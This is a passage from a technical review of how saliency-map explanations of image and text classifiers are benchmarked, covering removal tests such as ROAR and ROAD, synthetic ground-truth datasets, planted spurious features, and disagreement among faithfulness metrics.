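Jethani and colleagues point out that a network retrained on the selected pixels can learn the code too. Their alternative, EVAL-X, trains a single evaluator on images with random pixels missing. Which pixels are missing doesn't depend on the class, so there is no code to learn. Under EVAL-X, the accuracy of L2X's single pixels fell from 96.0 to 11.4 percent, about chance for ten digits. The same evaluator can also score any number of saliency methods without retraining for each one.

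Ordinary saliency methods can also reveal the correct label if the map is computed for that label. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, imagine a hospital note that contains the words "denies chest pain". The chance of readmission given the whole note is 55 percent. A map for the label "readmitted" gives "denies" a low score because the word counts against that label. If only the top-ranked words are kept, "denies" is dropped, the patient seems to have chest pain, and the chance of readmission given those words is 80 percent. Over many patients, the selected words could then predict the label better than the complete notes, which is a sign that the label influenced the selection.

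L2X's code would be more useful in a test that keeps the top pixels than in ROAR, which removes them. Removing one pixel leaves the rest of the digit visible, so a retrained network would stay accurate and the map would score poorly. But Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) prove in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* that a different kind of encoding gets the best possible score on ROAR.

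Puli and colleagues give an example with three independent yes-or-no features, *a*, *b* and *c*. The label equals *a* 90% of the time when *c* is 1, and equals *b* 90% of the time when *c* is 0. A map could mark *a* when *c* is 1 and *b* when *c* is 0, and never mark *c*. ROAR removes the marked feature, leaving *c* and whichever of *a* and *b* is irrelevant to this label, so a retrained model can only guess. No map could score better on ROAR, yet this one omits *c*, which determines whether *a* or *b* matters. Puli and colleagues call a map "encoding" if its choice of features provides information about the label that the values of those features don't.

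They also tried this with photographs. Each image had a patch of colour on the left and two animals on the right, one above the other. The colour determined which animal the image was labelled after, "dog" or "cat". Higher scores are better in every column of the table.

| What the map marks | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The colour and the animal it points to** | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
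| **Only the animal it points to** | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| **Always the bottom animal** | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |

The ROAR column gives the prediction error of a retrained model, and 0.69 is the error of a coin toss. ROAR therefore gives the same top score whether or not the map includes the colour. EVAL-X ranks the complete map first, but it still ranks the map that leaves out the colour above the one that always marks the bottom animal.

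STRIPE-X, Puli and colleagues' own test, takes the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty for any information about the label that comes from the choice of features rather than their values. The penalty has to be large enough, and the trained models used to estimate it may do so badly. The resulting order is also debatable. STRIPE-X ranks the third map, which marks the same place in every image, above the second because the third map's choice of features carries no information about the label. But someone who wants to know which animal determined the label will learn more from the second map, which is right every time.

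By omitting the colour, the map misrepresents both the model's reasoning and which features are relevant in the data. An accurate model has to use the colour, and the colour helps predict the label once the animals are known. ROAR can detect when a map leaves usable evidence in the photograph, but it misses this omission because the colour is useless for predicting the label after the animals have been removed.

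### Can a map lose information and score better?

In its 2026 version, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* argues more generally that ROAR can reward a map for becoming less informative about the model. The argument starts from the **data processing inequality**, the standard result in information theory that processing a message can't add information about its source. For example, a photocopy of a letter can't reveal more about the writer than the letter did.

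Let *Z* stand for the facts about the model that we want to learn, *A* for the saliency map and *X* for the photograph. Someone then processes the map, by blurring it for instance, without looking at the model again. For the processed map *Ã*,

$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\;\le\;I(Z;A\mid X)$$

The bar means that we hold the photograph fixed, since the map depends on both the photograph and the model. If processing the map improves its ROAR score, the improvement can't come from new information about the model.

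A two-bit counterexample shows that a map's ROAR score can improve while the map loses information about the model. In one version, the input is two independent coin tosses, and the label is the first. A third toss decides whether the model reads the first bit or the second. The original map is faithful and marks the bit that the model reads. The processing discards that information and always marks the first bit.

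1. Before processing, the map tells us which model we have, so it carries one bit of information about the model. Afterwards it is the same for both models and carries none.
2. For the model that reads the first bit, both maps mark the first bit. ROAR removes it, and a retrained model can only guess. Its accuracy is 50 percent with either map.
3. For the model that reads the second bit, the faithful map marks the second bit. ROAR removes it and leaves the first, which is the label, so a retrained model is right every time. With the processed map, ROAR removes the first bit and accuracy is 50 percent.
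4. On average, accuracy is 75 percent with the faithful map and 50 percent with the processed one. The information left about the label is half a bit in the first case and zero in the second.

The processed map gets the best possible ROAR score although it contains no information about the model. This result is wrong if the evaluation should measure model reasoning, but right if it should measure data relevance, because the processed map marks exactly the feature that determines the label. The counterexample therefore doesn't count against using ROAR to test where the information about the label is.

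Processing can also lose information without making a map less accurate. Blurring a speckled map loses information, but it might bring the map's ranking closer to the truth if the speckle was mostly noise. Conversely, reversing a map's ranking, so that the most important pixel comes last, loses no information, since anyone who knows about the reversal can undo it, but a user who reads the map in the normal way will be badly misled. The inequality limits how much information a map can carry about the model, but not how well people or benchmarks use that information. We therefore need other evidence to show that ROAR shouldn't score blurred maps higher.

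### Blurred maps and random blocks

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* tests two filters that use only the map. A Gaussian filter replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it, and max-pooling replaces it with the highest score in a 3-by-3 square. The experiments use CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200 (photographs of birds). They remove 10, 30 or 50 percent of the pixels, with five runs for each setting. Most of the maps were squared first, so negative scores don't explain the results.

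The two filters improved the ROAR result in 74 and 76 of 81 comparisons, and the ROAD result in 76 and 78. These counts show only the direction of the effect, and the comparisons aren't independent, since they share collections and saliency methods. Still, the pattern is hard to dismiss. Grad-CAM showed no clear gain from filtering, probably because its maps are already coarse blobs.

The paper also measures how scattered each mask is by its total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. A single solid patch has a lower total variation than scattered dots. Without filtering, a linear fit on total variation explained 82 to 95 percent of the variance in retrained accuracy among methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. Methods with smoother masks nearly always scored better.

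By itself, this correlation could mean that smoother methods really are better. A comparison of two random masks rules out that explanation for at least part of the effect. One mask removes pixels scattered at random, and the other removes a single rectangle placed at random. Neither depends on the model or on anything in the photograph. These are the retrained accuracies on CUB-200, in percent:

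| Pixels removed | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scattered at random** | 72.69 | 70.99 | 61.95 |
| **One random block** | 43.84 | 28.15 | 5.33 |

Deleting half the pixels as a block lowers accuracy by 43 points more than deleting half as scattered dots. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be alike, so the pixels around a single deleted one in a bird's wing still show the wing, while deleting a block may remove the whole wing.

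ROAR correctly shows that the photographs with a block missing contain less usable information about the label. But this isn't evidence that the ranking found the important pixels, because the block was placed at random. A randomly placed rectangle helps neither an engineer studying a model's reasoning nor a biologist looking for the diseased regions of a scan. If one saliency method produces dots and another produces patches, ROAR may score the patches higher even when the dots are in better places.

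ROAD has the same weakness, and the way it fills in removed pixels, noisy linear imputation, may add to it. Averaging the neighbours restores an isolated pixel quite well, because adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of about 0.89, but it can't restore the middle of a large hole, where the neighbours are missing too. So although the imputation hides the mask from the network, a solid mask still destroys more information than a scattered one of the same size.

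An earlier study, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), introduced a method called InputIBA, which did slightly worse under ROAR than Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps. The researchers suspected that the smoothness of the other methods' maps explained the difference. When they smoothed InputIBA's maps, its results became similar to those of the other two.

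*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* recommends caution in ranking methods by ROAR, rather than abandoning it, and reporting total variation alongside the scores. Readers could then at least see when the highest-ranked method also has the smoothest maps. The evidence comes from images, however, and the bias may be different for text because words don't duplicate their neighbours the way pixels do.

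### What about SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad?

Hooker and colleagues didn't explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects, did so well. The random-block result suggests that some of their advantage may come from the shape of the removed region rather than from better identifying what matters to the model. This is an inference, because the block experiment used different photographs and didn't include the original study's maps.

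A saliency map could plausibly score well on ROAR without reflecting the model. On Birdsnap, removing 90 percent of the pixels with SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad left the retrained networks with about 5 to 12 percent accuracy. On CUB-200, another set of bird photographs, removing a random rectangle covering 90 percent of the image left 5.3 percent. The datasets and training procedures differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a method can score in this range without locating the bird.

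ROAD gives mixed results for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. On CIFAR-10, they were among the best methods in its MoRF test when applied to Guided Backpropagation, but not when applied to Integrated Gradients. With noisy linear imputation and retraining, SmoothGrad ranked first among the four versions of Integrated Gradients, followed by Integrated Gradients itself, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. But Rong and colleagues found Integrated Gradients ahead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad on these small photographs even with mean-colour filling, so the original ranking may not hold for CIFAR-10 under any version of the test.

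Shape probably isn't the whole explanation. In the original Birdsnap results, retrained networks did about 43 points better with SmoothGrad-Squared's top tenth of pixels than with its bottom tenth. Both tenths come from the same smooth maps, so both are probably fairly solid patches. Most of the difference must then come from where the patches are, so the method does tend to rank informative regions above uninformative ones. It is still doubtful how much of its lead over methods with more scattered maps comes from better ranking.

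An evaluator could help settle this with a better control than scattered random pixels, by giving each photograph the SmoothGrad-Squared map of a different, randomly chosen photograph and running ROAR with the swapped maps. The swapped masks would have the same range of shapes as the real ones but no connection to the image, so they couldn't reveal its class. If they lowered accuracy almost as much as the real masks, most of the method's score would come from the shape of its masks. But the swapped masks might also lower accuracy because photographers tend to put the bird in the middle, so the evaluator would need a second control, such as moving each swapped mask to a random position.

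## Can models built to have a known answer settle the question?

Researchers use removal tests to try to work out which saliency map is right from changes in a model's performance. They can instead build the photographs, or the model, so that they know in advance what the model relies on, and then check whether a saliency map highlights it.

Ordinary photographs don't provide a known answer, because they show where the object is but not which pixels the classifier uses. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) illustrate this in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* with a classifier that detects baseball bats. The classifier may infer the bat from the hitter and the glove, without using the bat's own pixels. A map that highlights the bat is then wrong, even though people expect a good map to do this and the pointing game would count it as a success.

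### Objects pasted onto scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto scenes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, from another. Their dataset, BAM, has 100,000 images covering every pairing of ten objects with ten scenes. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene.

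A pasted dog should matter much more to the object network than to the scene network, and tests confirmed this. Removing the objects lowered the object network's accuracy from 91.1 to 9.7 percent, about chance, while the scene network's rose from 94.0 to 95.5 percent. Replacing the scenes with grey lowered the scene network's accuracy to 9.8 percent.

Yang and Kim claim only that the object matters more to one network than to the other, not that they know the correct score for any pixel. Their first metric is therefore the average score of the object's pixels for the object network minus the same average for the scene network. Among the saliency methods, Grad-CAM did best on this metric and the plain gradient did poorly. But both did best on two other metrics, which penalise highlighting things that don't matter. For one of these, Yang and Kim added a dog-like pattern optimised to leave the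 network's output almost unchanged. In over 80 percent of images, most of the other methods scored that area much higher once the pattern was there. So the ranking depended on the metric even within one benchmark.

They also trained ten scene networks. The first saw a dog in every image of one scene, the second in every image of two scenes, and so on up to all ten. They expected the dog to matter less as it became more common. Removing it from the bamboo forest images lowered accuracy on them by 14 to 21 points for the networks that had seen dogs in up to six scenes, and by at most 2 points for the rest. The dog's importance therefore fell abruptly between six and seven scenes. The designers can control how often the dog appears without controlling how much a network uses it, which depends on training.

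Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, made a stronger claim about a similar dataset. They put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network correctly classified 97 percent of the backgrounds when they contained no animal, so they took the correct map to be one that highlights only the background. They compared this map with those from 15 methods using SSIM, the image-similarity measure from the sanity checks. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which did so well under ROAR, scored below 0.1. A second version of the correct map weights the background by the map of the same scene without an animal. On that version, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.89 and 0.98.

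Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on this dataset and found that it was accurate with either the background or the animal alone. The 97 percent therefore shows that the background was enough for the network, but the network may still have used the animals, so a map that highlights them may be right.

### Leaving the model no alternative

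Zhou and colleagues address this by making everything except the planted feature useless for predicting the label. They take photographs of two similar bird species and replace every label with the result of a coin toss, so the birds no longer predict the labels. Then they alter every photograph that has one of the two labels, for example by stamping a watermark on it. More generally, if they keep each label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise, a network that ignores the planted feature has expected accuracy of at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*). With a coin toss and 200 test photographs, the chance that such a network gets 95 percent right is less than one in 10⁴³.

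They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks with five kinds of alteration: a watermark, blurred edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colour and a stripe of noise. Seventy percent of the networks passed 95 percent accuracy. For these, they measured how much of a map's total score fell inside the region *F* where the alteration could appear:

$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

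Here *sᵢ* is the score of pixel *i*. The measure applies to unaltered photographs too, because a network can recognise them by the missing watermark. The result should be close to 100 percent. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, averaging 69 percent for regions that covered an average of 40 percent of the image. An evenly spread score would give 40 percent. The methods often did better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was absent.

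Zhou and colleagues write that pixels outside the region cannot contribute to the high accuracy. That is plausible for a watermark but not for a darkened centre, because the brightness of a photograph's edges helps show whether someone has darkened its centre. Edge brightness is then a suppressor variable, which a good network may subtract from the brightness of the centre. If it does, a faithful map would highlight the edges and score lower, because the designers' correct map marks only the features associated with the label, not everything the network uses. Nobody has measured how much of SHAP's missing 31 percent comes from this.

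Watermarks raise a different problem. The watermark is the only informative feature, so it is the only one an accurate network can use, and the test can't distinguish a method that describes the network from one that describes the data. Zhou and colleagues can be confident of the answer because they ruled out cases where the network uses different features from the ones that are informative in the data.

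### A network that follows a rule

Kim and colleagues specify the labeling rule itself. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses small black images with up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They label the images by one of seven rules, train a network, and check that it is almost always right on new images of each combination of objects the rule covers. The label depends on one object in the two simple rules and on several in the five complex ones.

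A map counts as successful if more than half of its total score falls on the relevant objects. On the simple rules, most methods passed this threshold on average, though the gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation didn't. Only a version of DeepLIFT succeeded on every combination for both simple rules. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input. On the complex rules, the averages were mostly below one half. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object whatever the rule, so a user couldn't have told from its maps which rule the network followed.

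The black background probably explains part of this ranking. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline can't highlight black pixels, so its whole score has to fall on the white objects, an advantage the gradient lacks. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results fell far below the threshold, even on the simple rules.

Knowing the rule doesn't settle the correct map, either. One of the complex rules amounts to this: if there is a hitter, look for a glove, and if there isn't, look for the bat. (In the images, the small box is the hitter, the large box is the glove, B is a bat and A is no bat.)

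| Visible | Output |
|---|---|
| **Nothing, the glove alone or the hitter alone** | 0 |
| **The bat alone** | 1 |
| **Glove and bat** | 1 |
| **Hitter and bat** | 0 |
| **Hitter and glove** | 1 |
| **All three** | 1 |

For a picture with a hitter, a glove and a bat, Kim and colleagues' correct map highlights the hitter and the glove, and any score on the bat counts against a method. But if we erase one object at a time, only erasing the glove changes the output. Without the hitter, the output depends on the bat and is still 1. If we compute exact Shapley values against an empty picture, the hitter gets 0, the glove 0.5 and the bat 0.5. This map puts only half of its score on the hitter and the glove, so it fails, although it is calculated correctly.

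Kim and colleagues reasonably chose the map that follows the steps of the rule as they wrote it, but their checks confirm only that the network gives the right outputs. A network could give the same outputs by checking for the bat first and the hitter afterwards. *XAI-Units* (2025), a collection of unit tests with models defined by formulas, makes such choices more explicit. It calculates the correct scores relative to a stated baseline, on the grounds that most saliency methods use one.

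### Faults nobody suspects

Engineers mostly want saliency maps for finding faults they don't know about. Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 paper tested other faults besides the misleading background. In one test, they flipped a tenth of the training labels and compared the maps of a mislabelled photograph with the maps from a network trained on its correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps would not help anyone find the wrong labels. The maps may still be faithful, since a network can use the same part of a bird whether it learns the right name or the wrong one.

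They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The testers rated each network from 1 (definitely don't recommend) to 5. Those who saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps gave the network that relied on backgrounds a median rating of 2, compared with 4 for a sound network. Those who saw Integrated Gradients maps gave both networks a median of 3. Participants firmly rejected networks with the other faults, but mainly because they noticed wrong predictions, not because of the maps.

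Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, later studied X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To test whether a network relied on the planted signal, they added it to images the network had put in other classes and counted how many switched to the class trained with the signal. They called a network faulty if more than 85 percent switched and normal if fewer than 10 percent did.

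This is a better check than accuracy on the background alone, because it also identifies networks that ignore the signal. The table gives the similarity between each method's map of a tagged image and a map that highlights only the tag. A good method should score high for the faulty network and low for the normal one.

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty | Hand X-rays, normal | Dogs, faulty | Dogs, normal |
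|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradient** | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| **SmoothGrad** | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| **Integrated Gradients** | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| **Guided Backpropagation** | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag for the faulty networks. But on the dog photographs, three of them highlighted it almost as strongly for a network that ignored it, and the gradient highlighted it more strongly for that network than for a faulty one. An engineer who saw a bright tag on such a map would have learned very little about the network. All four methods also did poorly at revealing reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

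An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. Even a perfectly faithful map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so the failure to reveal the fault is due to the choice of images as much as to the method. Adebayo and colleagues nonetheless count this failure against the methods.

In a study with 200 participants, the median willingness to recommend a faulty network was 4 out of 5 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not the participants had been warned about possible false signals. The maps made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the network. Only participants who had been warned and used TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user names, so someone has to think of the false signal before TCAV can test for it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes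 the general conclusion and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown signals.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted faults of the kind an attacker might leave. They gave a ResNet-50 two more rounds of training on ImageNet, with a few images altered and relabelled, until it associated 12 hidden triggers with wrong classes. The triggers were of three kinds:

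- A small patch anywhere in the photograph. A smiley face produced the label "bullfrog" 95.8 percent of the time, and the other three patches worked at least 92 percent of the time.
- A visual style, such as a jaguar's coat. These worked 82 to 100 percent of the time.
- An object that was already in the photograph. A fork produced "cicada" 30.8 percent of the time, and the other three objects worked less than half the time.

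They ran 16 saliency methods on photographs with a patch and compared each map with the patch's position. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector, even though the researchers had supplied images containing the trigger, which an engineer would not have. The patch's outline is only an approximate answer, since the network may react only to the smiley's eyes. A map that highlighted only the eyes would score badly but still reveal the trigger. Casper and colleagues call the task one way of gaining evidence about a tool's usefulness, not a sufficient measure of it.

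### Sixteen benchmarks, no agreed winner

*Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart, 2026) reviews 16 image benchmarks of this kind, which together had tested 32 explanation methods. It sorts the benchmarks by how their designers obtained the correct answer. In 12, the label depends on some element of the image, and the correct map is wherever that element is. In three, the designers set the elements' relative importance, sign or weight in advance. In the last, FunnyBirds, the designers remove parts of computer-generated birds and measure how much the output changes. The review places BAM in different groups in its text and its summary table. Twelve of the 16 benchmarks only mark each pixel as important or not, and 13 score a map by how well it lines up with the marked region.

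The review found no agreement on the best explanation method. It compares the winners that each study reported and doesn't rerun the methods on common data, so some of the disagreement may come from different networks and different lists of candidates. Thirteen of the 32 methods appear in only one benchmark. But the tests described above also differ in what they count as correct:

| Test | What a correct map highlights | Most successful saliency method |
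|---|---|---|
| **Yang and Kim, two networks** | The object, more for one network than the other | Grad-CAM |
| **Adebayo and colleagues, 2020** | The whole background | Integrated Gradients |
| **Adebayo and colleagues, 2020, second version** | The background, weighted by a map without the animal | VarGrad |
| **Zhou and colleagues** | Anywhere the alteration could appear | SHAP |
| **Kim and colleagues, simple rules** | The object named in the rule | DeepLIFT |
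| **Adebayo and colleagues, 2022, known tag** | The tag | Guided Backpropagation |

Benchmarks with other kinds of data have not identified one best method either. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which uses artificial tables of numbers, reports that no method was best under all conditions.

### From built models to ordinary ones

As the correct answer becomes more certain, the model becomes less like the ones people use. *ShapBPT* (2026) goes furthest towards certainty. A real classifier may use only part of an object, so one of the paper's experiments replaces the classifier with a formula that gives the share of the object's pixels that are visible. Each pixel of the object then has the same Shapley value, and every other pixel has a value of zero. But the formula isn't a neural network, so the experiment couldn't include the Grad-CAM family.

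Mosaics, by contrast, work with any classifier, without retraining. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, arrange four photographs in a square, two of them from the class they want explained, and measure how much of the saliency map's positive score falls on those two. They have to assume that evidence for a class lies mainly in the photographs of that class. One of their mosaics combines Bernese mountain dogs with Greater Swiss mountain dogs, which look much alike. A classifier could easily treat some features of one breed as evidence for the other, and a faithful map would then do worse on the test.

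For text, Sarpong and Commey recommend a protocol by Bastings and colleagues. Researchers plant words as shortcuts for an ordinary classifier, confirm that the trained model uses them, and then check whether the saliency maps rank them near the top. Adebayo and colleagues noted in 2022 that the results varied with the task and the shortcut.

Yang and Kim concede that success on BAM doesn't guarantee correct maps of real photographs, but argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. That argument is reasonable if the test is easy for every method, but less convincing if a detail such as a black background favours some of them.

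To narrow the gap, Zhou and colleagues suggest that before interpreting the real model, developers train a similar one that is certain to use a known feature and check whether their chosen method finds it. A hospital worried about tags could plant one in its own X-rays. It would also need to run the method on a network that ignores the tag. A good result would apply only to faults of that kind, since the methods that highlighted tags in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments had trouble with blur.

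## How should a benchmark be chosen when rankings and aims differ?

Different benchmarks often favor different saliency methods. Tomsett and colleagues studied this problem on one small convolutional network that labels 86 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They made saliency maps for all 10,000 test images with four methods: the size of the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which is related to LRP. They also included an edge detector as a control.

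They scored each map by removing up to 100 pixels, either the most relevant first (MoRF) or the least relevant first (LeRF). A third metric, which they call faithfulness, alters one pixel at a time and correlates the pixels' scores with the changes in the output. They ran every test twice, replacing pixels once with the mean colour and once with random colours.

To measure reliability, they treated each image as a judge who ranks the methods, and calculated how well the judges agree. The statistic is Krippendorff's alpha:

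$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *Dₒ* is the disagreement among the judges and *Dₑ* is the disagreement that chance would produce. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for MoRF with the mean colour and 100 pixels removed. Leaving out the edge detector lowered it to 0.37, and using random colours as well lowered it to 0.13.

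These numbers are easier to judge with only two methods. If one method wins on a share *p* of a large number of images, alpha is (2*p* − 1)². An alpha of 0.65 then means winning on 90 percent of the images, 0.48 means 85 percent and 0.13 means 68 percent. Tomsett and colleagues compared more than two methods, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that 0.65 is a demanding standard. Low agreement is a problem for a doctor who wants the best map of one scan. It matters less to a developer choosing one method for thousands of images, because a method that wins on 68 percent of 10,000 images is clearly ahead.

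The developer's problem is instead that the average rankings depended on the test. With MoRF, the gradient multiplied by the input came first when the mean colour replaced the pixels, and SHAP came first when random colours replaced them. With LeRF, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, SHAP came third and the gradient multiplied by the input came last.

Tomsett and colleagues found two likely causes of this reversal. Maps that resemble edge drawings give low scores to large areas of even colour, and overwriting those areas removes little information, so these maps do well on LeRF. They do badly on MoRF because overwriting edges with the mean colour only changes their contrast. The other likely cause is that SHAP and the gradient multiplied by the input produce negative scores, and LeRF removes the most negative pixels first, not the ones closest to zero. Both methods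 did worse than random on LeRF overall, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network was at most 80 percent confident.

### Other networks, other datasets

One network isn't enough to tell how common these reversals are, and Tomsett and colleagues present their results only to illustrate what can go wrong. Gevaert and colleagues extended the study to 14 methods and eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. Most pairs of metrics correlated weakly. Changing the replacement value within one metric mattered less, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.92 on ImageNet.

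These correlations concern which images a method explains well. The best method also varied, both by metric and by dataset. On the larger photographs, Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP did well on some metrics and DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT on others, perhaps because Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP produce coarse maps while the other two produce fine ones. DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several reference images and needs much more computation, beat DeepLIFT on 60 to 80 percent of ImageNet photographs by most metrics, but lost to it on most MNIST images.

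In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) ranked eight methods in 26 test cases, each a combination of a dataset, a convolutional network and a removal order. They then changed one of these three at a time and counted how often the rankings before and after the change had a correlation above 0.8.

| What changed | Rankings that stayed similar |
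|---|---|
| **The network** | 2 of 18 |
| **The dataset** | 5 of 18 |
| **MoRF or LeRF** | 0 of 9 |

With eight methods, 0.8 is a fairly strict threshold, because the correlation falls to 0.76 if one method drops from first to fifth and the others keep their order. Some of the changes were still large. Guided Backpropagation did very well on ImageNet with a VGG-19 network, but was third from last on Food-101 with the same type of network. ROAD, which hides the removed pixels better, didn't produce a strong correlation between any of the four cases Duan and colleagues tried.

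The newest comparable study, *DocXEval* (2026), covers models that interpret documents. It reports that two of its faithfulness metrics did not correlate with any of the others. Two other metrics each gave similar rankings whether they altered 20, 40 or 60 percent of the input.

### Noise or different quantities?

Two metrics can correlate weakly because both measure the same thing badly or because each measures a different thing well. Averaging them helps in the first case, as it would with two inaccurate thermometers. In the second case, it produces a number with no useful meaning, like the average of a temperature and an air pressure.

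A low correlation between metrics can mean that they measure different things or that one of them is noisy. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a metric called SaCo, which sorts pixels into groups by their scores and replaces each group separately. For every pair of groups, the gap between their scores counts in the map's favour if replacing the higher-scoring group has the larger effect, and against it otherwise. SaCo correlated at only 0.18 to 0.22 with four existing metrics, which correlated at 0.48 on average among themselves. Wu and colleagues suggest that SaCo captures an aspect of faithfulness that the others miss. They may be right, but the low correlations could also come from noise in SaCo. The four existing metrics all delete pixels cumulatively in order of rank, which could explain why they agree more with each other.

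Psychologists have a standard formula for this situation:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

*R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures, the share of each one's variance that isn't noise. If both reliabilities are 0.5, two measures of the same thing will correlate at only 0.5. If both are 0.9 and the observed correlation is 0.2, the underlying quantities correlate at about 0.22, so noise can't be the main reason the correlation is low.

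Estimating a metric's reliability requires repeating the same measurement. Gevaert and colleagues ran Sensitivity-n 100 times on the same images. This metric deletes random sets of *n* pixels and correlates each set's total score with the change in the output. On large photographs, the random choice of pixels caused much more of the variation than the random choice of segments did in their own version, which deletes whole segments. Noise therefore probably explains some of the weak correlations involving Sensitivity-n.

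Noise of this kind can't explain why MoRF and LeRF disagree when the mean colour replaces the pixels. Nothing in the procedure is random, so repeating it on the same network and images gives identical results. Duan and colleagues also found that rankings hardly changed late in a single training run, although they might have differed more in an independent run. Much of the disagreement therefore looks systematic.

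*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that established definitions of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations differently. This can happen even without noise. Suppose a zebra classifier outputs 0.6 if stripes are visible on the neck or the flank, plus 0.4 if a mane is visible. For a photograph that shows all three, one map ranks the neck first and another ranks the mane first.

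| Top-ranked feature | Output with only this feature | Output without this feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Neck stripes** | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| **Mane** | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The neck map ranks higher on sufficiency, because the neck alone preserves more of the output than the mane alone does. But the mane map ranks higher on comprehensiveness, because the output falls when the mane is removed and doesn't fall when the neck is. Both measurements are exact and true of the classifier.

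Even when metrics disagree systematically, some may not measure anything worth knowing. A metric could consistently give compact masks better scores, as ROAR does with random rectangles. Models with a known answer can help detect this, provided their designers have said which question the answer addresses.

### What an average rank hides

If we average rankings, the winner depends on how many metrics of each type we happen to include. In the zebra example, the maps tie when we average the two rankings. Adding another metric similar to comprehensiveness puts the mane map ahead, while adding one similar to sufficiency puts the neck map ahead.

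Duan and colleagues use a more elaborate average, Meta-Rank. For each pair of methods *p* and *q*, they calculate the share *P* of test cases in which *p* beats *q*, and look for scores *κ* that satisfy

$$\kappa_p-\kappa_q=\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

Eight methods form 28 pairs, so eight scores can usually satisfy these equations only approximately. The gradient multiplied by the input scored highest at 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients at 2.07 and DeepLIFT at 1.08. The other five methods had negative scores. The gap between the top two corresponds to winning 56 percent of the time, or about 15 of the 26 cases, which gives little reason to prefer one to the other.

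Meta-Rank may suit someone who needs a default method and knows nothing about the network to be explained, but it is less useful to someone who knows the network. LRP came fifth overall but was the worst method for Inception-v4 on ImageNet when the most relevant pixels were overwritten first. Duan and colleagues hope that a wider variety of test cases will neutralise the bias from overwriting pixels. Averaging would cancel a bias that varied randomly between cases, but all 26 cases overwrite pixels, so any advantage this gives to compact masks could survive in the average.

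Some researchers instead average over saliency methods and treat agreement between them as a sign that a map is right. DFKI's catalogue of metrics lists several papers that do this, along with others that use SHAP as the reference. It also repeats a warning that this can spread biases the methods share.

### Purpose, breadth or practical success

Some researchers argue that an evaluator should state the purpose before choosing a metric. Sarpong and Commey cite a scheme by Doshi-Velez and Kim that sorts evaluations by how close they are to real use: tests without people, simplified tasks with lay people, and real tasks with experts. Most evaluations of saliency maps involve no people. Sarpong and Commey write that tests with experts are rare but often the most relevant to decisions. Gevaert and colleagues also conclude that the choice of metric should depend on the use.

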